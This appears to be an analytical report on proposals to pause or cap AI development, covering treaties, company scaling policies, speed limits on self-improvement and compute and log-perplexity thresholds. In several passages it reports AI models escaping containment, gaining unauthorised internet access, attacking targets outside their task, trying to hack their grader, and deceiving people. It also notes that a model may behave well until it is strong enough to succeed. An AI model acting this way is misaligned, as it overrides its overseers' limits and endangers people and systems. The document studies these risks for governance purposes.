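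Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, compared such fears to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". If superintelligence needs methods nobody has invented, the faults of present methods show little about whether people could control it. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* replies that after one more breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, training an AGI might take only a few months, so governments need rules before then. The comparison also fits less well now, because developers in 2026 can examine systems that do expert work in many fields, whereas engineers in 1920 had no turbojet to examine.

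A more serious objection is that although present methods are inadequate, AI could be used to find better ones, as Carlsmith proposes. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones are more likely to be dangerous themselves. They concede that the plan might work if developers were much more careful than they are now, but call it an irresponsible gamble. MIRI makes the stronger claim that building superintelligence with anything like current understanding should be expected to end in human extinction. But the argument about the burden of proof requires only that nobody has yet shown that the methods would work, which is hard to dispute.

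Critics of the second premise expect failures to start small. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, people remained in control, and they can use such episodes to improve their defences. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences will always keep up. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker, and even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the advantage for a time. Small failures are also a poor guide to how a system that understands its situation will behave, because such a system would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to succeed.

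Waiting also involves irreversible losses, namely the deaths included in Bostrom's formula. The second premise is most persuasive to people who care about future generations, or who think the end of humanity is worse than the same number of separate deaths.

Someone can accept both premises and still ask how much proof developers should have to provide. Casar, the congressman who proposed banning superintelligence, told reporters that letting companies follow their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call. Physicists met such a burden of proof before they switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, when some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. They pointed out that cosmic rays had been hitting the planet with more energy for billions of years. Developers of superintelligence have no comparable natural experiment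 to cite.

PauseAI asks for a guarantee, which no engineer can give. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre uses the word more practically, to mean a probability together with a reason to believe it. But it is hard to say what that probability should be. Suppose a regulator accepts a one in a million chance that a dam will fail and kill 1,000 people, an expected loss of 0.001 lives. With 8 billion lives at stake, keeping the same expected loss would require a risk of about one in 8 trillion, which nobody could demonstrate for a new technology. The required confidence therefore cannot rise in strict proportion to the stakes, as a literal reading of the 2023 letter might suggest it should, unless the aim is to set a condition nobody can meet. None of the five proposals specifies an acceptable figure.

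The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, would place the burden of proof on those who want to stop AI development. Under the plan it summarises in *New AI safety treaty paper out*, countries would pause only when AI safety institutes determined that the risks had become unacceptable. If the institutes could not tell whether they had, development would continue, whereas under the Statement it would remain prohibited.

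### Whether "until" means "never"

Critics also object that a condition without a date amounts to a permanent ban. The proposals partly support this objection. PauseAI accepts that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, and says that nobody should ever train such systems if so. MIRI's draft treaty has no expiry date, and Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last decades if necessary. The United States and China could each veto any lasting change to the limit, so whichever country expected to lose a renewed race could keep the ban in place. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Other countries could still attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

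Supporters can reply that a regulator that rejects an unproven drug does not ban it forever, because the company can come back with better results. But the company knows what results it needs, because the regulator published its standards in advance. The comparison holds for AI only if somebody specifies beforehand what progress on alignment would be enough.

Of the five proposals, Scher and colleagues' comes closest to doing this. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions when:

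- alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field;
- experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
- a globally monitored project is ready to proceed with caution.

They do not specify how many years or which problems, and say that world leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Each added condition would make it less likely that all of them are ever met at once. *A Narrow Path* reserves its last phase for developing a science of intelligence, including ways to measure it. This order makes sense because nobody can write a precise condition about something they cannot measure. Aguirre's condition for raising his cap, "provable safety guarantees", cannot be met for now.

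A more exact condition could require researchers to find hidden aims that outsiders had trained into a series of models. If the researchers succeeded in all of n independent attempts, they could be 95 per cent confident that their method failed less often than about 3/n. At that confidence level, 300 straight successes would put the failure rate below 1 per cent, and 3,000 would put it below 0.1 per cent. A laboratory might achieve this within a few years. But the result would apply only to models like those in the test, and a superintelligence might hide its aims much better.

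So a precise test may miss the danger, while people would argue about whether a condition broad enough to cover it had been met. Raising the limit in stages would make the problem more manageable. If regulators studied the existing models for three years before each tenfold increase, raising the limit from MIRI's 10^24 operations to Aguirre's 10^27 would take nine years. MIRI's draft already includes a review conference every three years, which could decide on each increase. At some point the next increase might still produce a superintelligence, and somebody would have to decide whether to risk it.

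### What became of the proposals

No laboratory announced a pause in response to the 2023 letter, and no government imposed one. That December, Google introduced Gemini Ultra, which it said beat GPT-4 on most tests. Tens of thousands of people signed the Statement in late 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. PauseAI still campaigns for a treaty. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, it calls the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and warns that its money would run out in October 2026. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet, and suggest that governments start with transparency and confidence-building measures.

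ControlAI later turned to lobbying, and reports in *The Direct Institutional Plan* that it has drafted bills for Britain and the United States. In September 2026, more than 70 members of the British Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Two weeks later, Lord Wood, answering for the government, said that Britain regulates most AI systems "at the point of use" (UK Parliament, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). All five proposals would intervene earlier, because a superintelligence might do harm before anyone used it.

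The American bill from Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is more detailed. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could overthrow the government or otherwise disempower humanity. AI that only matches people is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. Chen and his co-authors, who believe that the models of early 2026 already had general intelligence, could reasonably conclude that the ban would cover products already on sale. The bill would therefore turn disputes about AGI into questions of criminal law, with sentences of up to 20 years. It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, which existing models have.

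The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had established rules and a process for reviewing models. A government could do that in a couple of years without anyone having learned how to control a superintelligence. The ban has no conditions for ending it, which makes it stricter than the Statement.

The bill had no number when Sanders and Casar unveiled it on 23 September 2026. By early December, no government had adopted such a moratorium. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives the bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies support it. Trump, who describes AI as a race with China, told the United Nations the day before the unveiling that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Sanders responds to the worry about China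 by noting that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable agreement between the United States and China, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

The US government ordered one halt in 2026, which covered the use of models but not their training. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* reports that Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and that the company said people could already reproduce the vulnerability at issue in rival systems. The article concludes that people cannot uninvent knowledge once it has spread, and that governments should concentrate on the most dangerous uses of AI. A July article in the magazine Persuasion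 argues for an immediate American ban, followed by an international one. Building superintelligence would still take an industrial operation large enough for governments to monitor, but better algorithms and smaller chips could change that within a few years.

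## Limits that AI companies set for themselves

While governments have debated bans, the leading AI companies have written their own limits. Anthropic published the first detailed policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. All three policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which the company must take extra precautions before going further.

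### How a capability threshold works

A company first names a way a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and then describes how much help would be too much. OpenAI sets the limit at a model that gives people with basic technical training "meaningful" help in creating a known biological threat.

A direct test of this would involve making a weapon, so staff use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods or trials in which volunteers plan how to obtain a pathogen. According to Anthropic's May 2025 safety report on its model Claude Opus 4, plans by volunteers who had only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while plans by volunteers who also had the model scored 63 per cent. Testers generally use a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because a clever user or someone who stole the model might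 get round the refusals.

Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it did not conclude that the model had done so. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway, mainly better protection against theft of the model and filters that block answers about weapons. Without those safeguards, Anthropic's policy at the time would have required it to withhold the model.

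Developers test their models at intervals, so a model could cross a dangerous threshold unnoticed between two tests. To allow for this, they set a warning threshold below the dangerous one. The gap between the two has to be at least as large as the progress they expect between tests. If a developer tests every six months and progress becomes twice as fast, it must either double the gap or test every three months.

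Such a threshold has, at least in outline, all five parts of a stopping criterion. The company measures an ability, compares it with a written description, withholds the model, releases it once the safeguards are good enough, and makes each decision itself. This is more complete than OpenAI's old promise to stop competing. But the release condition concerns only the safeguards, so a developer that keeps improving them can keep making its models more capable.

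### Three policies and no top level

Anthropic last rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The table compares it with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
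| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |
| Threshold for AI research | AI dramatically speeds up research | "High": a good engineering assistant for every researcher. "Critical": a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI progress well above historical rates, or AI that can replace any research team at similar cost |
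| What crossing it requires | A public report on the risk and the safeguards | Safeguards before release, and at Critical during development too | An approved safety case |
| When work must wait | If Anthropic leads the field and considers the risk of catastrophe significant | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Release waits for approval |

OpenAI has since added to its rules. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release, with safety cases as evidence.

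None of the three companies has named a level at which it would stop for good. Anthropic modelled its original levels on the biosafety levels for laboratories, which end at four, but it left its own fourth level and everything above it to be defined later. OpenAI has to halt development at its Critical level, but only until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, eWeek reported that OpenAI's models had reached Critical for cyberattacks and that the company was overhauling its controls. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rates Critical in that area.

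The companies also make their precautions depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may relax a requirement if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and judges that the overall risk will not rise much. Google DeepMind notes that its security measures achieve far less if others don't adopt them. Each point is reasonable on its own, but together they could let standards fall step by step, as each company justifies lowering its standards by pointing to the last company that did so.

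### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. It removed that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping training while competitors went ahead would help nobody. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay development, but only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

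According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one company would change who leads the field without bringing about the wider deliberation that is needed. A credible slowdown would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. The company said this would be hard because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". It said it wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The same week, OpenAI said instead that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules.

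The argument against pausing alone has some force, since the work may move to a more careless developer. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The difference by 2026 was that it had more to lose by keeping the promise, and people rely on promises because they are supposed to hold even then.

The remaining commitment would work better if other companies copied it. If every developer agreed to wait whenever it was in the lead and saw a significant risk, the leader would stop until a rival overtook it, and the rival would then have to stop too. Capability could still rise slowly as companies took turns in the lead, but none could get far ahead. When the rule binds only one company, that company gives up only its lead, which makes this the kind of pause that worries Bostrom least. Anthropic can also avoid the delay by deciding that it is level with OpenAI, because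 the rule applies only when it is ahead.

### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

On 10 November 2026, when it was about to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. This is one of its most important thresholds, and it applies if the acceleration is either observed or expected. Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done.

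A 2025 version of the policy put a number on such a threshold. Anthropic counted acceleration as dramatic if two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, happened in one year. It measured progress in effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were more computing power. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was growth of about 1,200-fold (35 × 35) in one year.

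METR had published its own estimate five days before the filing, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, it found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. METR also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

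Doubling the pace and making two years of progress in one are not interchangeable measurements here. METR used a later baseline, when progress may already have been faster than the 2018 to 2024 average, and it looked at tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. Research also includes choosing what to work on, where AI may help less. Anthropic could therefore accept METR's figure and still say that current models had not crossed the threshold by themselves. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

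The filing did not stop training. Twenty days later Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model, but Amodei called the delay proactive, so it is hard to say what the threshold itself changed. If the pace of progress has doubled, as measured, that also affects every other threshold in the policy. Anthropic planned to report on risk every three to six months, and six months would now bring as much progress as a year did before.

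### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice between August and October 2026, both times after models had escaped containment. In August, it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. On 6 September, its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, describe AI executives who believe they cannot safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

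Two weeks after Pachocki's warning, an internal OpenAI model again got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now trains frontier models without live internet access, uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the containment, and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

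Each of these pauses followed an escape, much as an aircraft type is grounded after an accident until engineers find and repair the fault. That is a sensible response, and *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But because only an escape triggered a pause, a model that was more capable and either better behaved or better at hiding what it did would not have triggered one.

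Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

This is the clearest case of a company giving up a product because of its own standard. However, the standard concerned the model's behaviour, not its capability. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company can use a test like this to reject one model after another without limiting how capable a passing model can be.

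### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

Amodei thought that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he compares alignment research on those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom makes much the same argument for a short pause late in development.

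Two events changed his mind about the pace. The first was that AI began to advance much faster in the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which he says a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

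His forecast depends on capability rising while alignment stays as poor as it was. Developers have improved their containment since July, so the forecast may be too pessimistic. But the September escape happened after OpenAI had paused once to deal with the problem.

Amodei's September plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei turns the plan into an outline for an American law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

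1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block internal training as well as releases.
3. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors do.
4. A speed limit would delay the use of a much more capable model to improve the next one.
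5. Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The fifth principle would make thresholds like the ones companies now set for themselves legally binding. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law.

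He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that people can build it safely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is less confident that they can. Curi and colleagues quote him as saying that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is above 10 per cent, and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also thinks the company is trying its best.

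In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good practice can make the risk very small. He concedes that good practice solves most problems with current systems. He doubts Anthropic's strategy of leading the field so that others copy its safety measures, because a leader also draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence.

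### A speed limit on self-improvement

The speed limit is the newest of the five principles. Amodei says AI companies have used their models for years to help with routine work, such as writing code that filters training data. The other extreme would be "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding, and the successor does the same. He thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it.

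Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to enhance the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait on its own, of 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, although staff may use the model for safety and security work in the meantime. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of the commercial pressure on the company. Amodei says the period may grow.

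A waiting period has little effect while people still do much of the work. If a new generation takes six months, a 14-day wait adds at most 8 per cent, and probably less, since the previous model can keep helping. But if AI could design and train a better successor in two days, the wait would take up most of the cycle. A year has room for about 26 waits of 14 days, six of 60 or four of 90. The rule therefore serves its purpose of preventing a runaway series of quick improvements.

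A limit on the number of steps a developer can take in a year does not limit their size, so the developer could save up improvements and make each new model a larger advance. Someone also has to decide what counts as capabilities research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some ways and also more useful, so a team could describe the work as either safety or capabilities research.

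Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a 14-day wait per generation is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that after six more generations Anthropic could no longer stop AI, so the waits would total 84 days. He compares the policy to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the driver ought to stop.

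By the same arithmetic, the waits that Amodei wants the law to require would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra year or more that he says could greatly reduce the risk. His legislative proposal is therefore consistent with his own reasoning, unlike Anthropic's voluntary version. Häggström would reject both, since he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

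Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the waiting period is one of several steps Anthropic has already taken. The company has delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve their alignment and better protect them from theft. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Dozens of technical staff have moved from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. Anthropic has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and evaluators from METR now work inside the company.

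Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts their lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, so six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. The steps therefore put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. Some of them end when certain conditions are met. Training resumes once the company is satisfied with its progress on safety and security, and releases resume once the filters are better. But Anthropic has not published how much progress it requires or how good the filters must be, and Amodei describes the steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

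### OpenAI's limit relative to people

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limiting how capable AI becomes rather than how fast it improves. OpenAI wants "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with developers demonstrating sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggests log-perplexity as a shared measure, and says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

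*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a statement in which Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and "as human capabilities grow". If human capabilities rose by 2 per cent a year and better safeguards raised the permitted ratio of AI to human capability by 10 per cent a year, the limit would rise by 12.2 per cent a year and more than triple in ten years. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, read the post as a "way of saying there are no limits".

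A limit that rises only when certain conditions are met still binds when they aren't, so that criticism is too harsh. But the condition that people become more capable is partly circular, because they do so largely by using better tools, and AI is now among the best of them. If a scientist with an AI assistant counts as a more capable human being, each more capable model raises the limit for the next one. OpenAI would have to specify whether it means people with or without AI's help.

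In their post, Altman and Brockman base their case on the premise that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Whether this is true depends on what "perfectly aligned" includes. If it includes obeying people whenever they tell the system to change course or switch itself off, then people control the system in the ordinary sense, however intelligent it is.

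Obedience is not much use, though, to people who don't know what to order. A perfectly obedient system running a country's electricity grid might make a million decisions a day. If an engineer could review 50 a day, checking them all would take 20,000 engineers, and even they might not understand the reasons for them. The system would stop as soon as they told it to, but they might not know when to tell it.

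The premise is plausible for a very large gap in ability, although it doesn't specify how large a gap is too large. Patients, for example, keep control of their treatment without knowing as much as a surgeon. A good surgeon explains the main options honestly, and a perfectly aligned AI would presumably do the same. But patients can also get a second opinion and look at the surgeon's record, whereas a second opinion on a superintelligence would have to come from another AI. A more immediate difficulty is that if people cannot understand the system, they cannot confirm that it is perfectly aligned.

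If even perfect alignment would leave people without control, as OpenAI's leaders assume, they have a reason for a stricter rule than the one they propose. The limit should rise only when new methods help people understand and monitor the system, or when people's own abilities grow, and not when alignment methods alone improve. Tying the first threshold to monitoring fits this assumption well, but the later thresholds don't fit it because they can loosen with general confidence in safety.

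People in the industry disagree about whether humans should keep control. Lotz reports that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems, a view that Amodei has rejected.

Constantin observes that OpenAI does not say in its proposal where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't. OpenAI does say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed people. It took a similar view in 2023, when it said in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, and admitted that it did not yet know how to arrange this.

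### Which kind of limit settles what is enough

Suppose the best model scores 100 on some scale of capability and scores rise by 20 points a year. Without any limit, models will reach 150 in two and a half years. A speed limit that halves the pace delays this to five years, after which scores keep rising. A movable limit holds models at 150 until safeguards are good enough, which might take a month or a century. A final limit holds them at 150 however good the safeguards become.

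A speed limit gives safety researchers more time, but it can't define what is enough, and Amodei doesn't intend it to. The extra time is valuable only if researchers use it well and if more time can solve the remaining problems.

A movable limit temporarily defines "enough" as the highest level at which the risk is acceptable. The thresholds in the three companies' policies, Amodei's fifth principle and OpenAI's proposal are all limits of this kind. If nobody ever develops adequate safeguards, such a limit becomes permanent even though nobody chose it as the final level. OpenAI accepts this in principle, since Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender control of the future. Their commitment would be easier to believe if they had described what evidence would convince them that adequate safeguards would never be developed.

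Only a final limit would settle what counts as enough, and none of the three companies has proposed one. That is reasonable, because anyone who fixed a level today would be guessing at the dangers and benefits beyond it. But their movable limits leave out the other two senses of "enough", whether a purpose needs more capability and whether more would add much. A company could include these without fixing a final level. Before each large training run, it could require its staff to name something worthwhile that the current model cannot do, and to show why better software, cheaper access or a specialised tool would not be sufficient. If they could not do both, the company would have a reason to stop even with perfect safeguards.

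## How to measure whether a limit has been reached

A movable limit works only if developers can tell when they have reached it. Before training starts, they know how much compute a model will take, and during pretraining they can check its log-perplexity. Benchmark scores, the length of the tasks it can complete and tests for dangerous abilities require a finished model. Nobody can tell how much AI research a model will do until researchers have worked with it. Later measurements tend to relate more closely to danger, but they leave less time to act.

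### Counting operations

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute as the measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26. Crossing these thresholds gives developers extra duties but doesn't require them to stop.

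An operation count measures the scale of a training run, and inspectors can compare it with the developer's chips and electricity use, but it doesn't measure the quality of the methods. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as MIRI's draft treaty assumes, then after three years a fixed cap allows a model that would have needed 27 times the cap at the start. To keep the permitted ability constant, regulators would have to lower a cap of 10^26 operations to about 3.7 × 10^24 by then.

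Vladimir Nesov's recent guess is roughly in line with that rate. He estimates the gain from methods that became available in 2026 at about three times, in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. He is inferring this as an outsider, and the rate may be rising. If AI's help doubled the pace at which methods improve, the yearly factor would be 3 × 3 = 9, and after three years the cap would allow 9³ = 729 times as much.

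The American thresholds already miss many leading models. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, often far fewer. These include models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure. Nesov points out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10^25. If better methods make training three times as efficient each year, that tenfold cut would offset about two years of improvement.

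backslashN sees this as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another commenter in the thread draws the consequence that secret projects would be easier than planners assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

Compute still matters a great deal, because developers use it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. But a cap on each training run doesn't limit the total, because developers can spread compute over many runs. They can also train a small model on a large one's outputs, unless the rule counts the compute for both models, as Aguirre's does. Or they can use more compute when the model is in use, which a cap on training doesn't limit. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares extra training to better intuition and extra computation during use to more careful thought.

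### OpenAI's curve

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed log-perplexity as a measure that all developers could share. It reflects better methods as well as more compute, and it remains informative after models have mastered ordinary tests. Developers can also calculate it before reinforcement learning begins.

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as Raschka does, an average error of 0.69 means that the model gave the correct token an average probability of e^(−0.69), or about one half. This average is a geometric mean, which a few very bad predictions can pull down a long way.

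The table shows some of OpenAI's figures converted this way. Its last column shows scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score for the finished model.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | ECI, Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
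| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). That is a typical probability of about 50 per cent, only two percentage points higher than the unreleased model's. At METR's estimated rate of decline for 2026, 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the slower rate of earlier years, reaching 0.70 would take almost a year and a half. If the recent rate holds, developers have very little time to agree on a limit in this range.

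Pachocki does not know what the new capabilities will be, and says developers may not be testing for them yet. Yudkowsky pointed out when OpenAI published the curve that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Nobody knows how low the figure can go, either. Text is never fully predictable, so even the best possible predictor would make some error. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 removes a fifth of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.60, but two thirds if it is 0.67.

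Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. The proposal specifies what to measure and what developers would do, and partly specifies when the limits would lift. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 suggests a trigger level, though he does not formally propose it as one. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that he does not name anyone to judge whether developers have complied.

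### One text, two scores

Companies' figures are not directly comparable, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models each make a total error of 76 units on the same passage. If one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens, its model has an error of 0.76 per token. If the other company's software splits it into 130, its model has an error of 0.58 per token and appears to be well past Pachocki's range, although it predicts the passage no better.

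Davidmanheim raised this problem on the day of the proposal, since Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff answered that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy. The arithmetic is easy, since dividing by characters instead of tokens gives both models the same score, 0.19 if the passage has 400 characters. But Davidmanheim also objected that companies that want a common rule shouldn't leave their rivals to explain why it is unfair.

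The choice of test text also matters, because a model trained mostly on code will predict code well and poetry badly. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that families of models also differ in their data, training methods and tokens. He adds that OpenAI's curve may not account for a change in tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the company admits its test text is small. He would still like every developer to publish a curve, because each company's trend is informative even if nobody can compare levels between companies. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily assemble a shared test text.

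### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's curve and welcomed OpenAI's openness, but argued that loss (his term for log-perplexity) has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for the Sonnet models of 2024 and early 2025, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. An unreleased model, which Anthropic's staff already use, reached 0.225 in November and scored 186.3 on the capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. A limit that applied only to released products would therefore not cover the company's most capable system.

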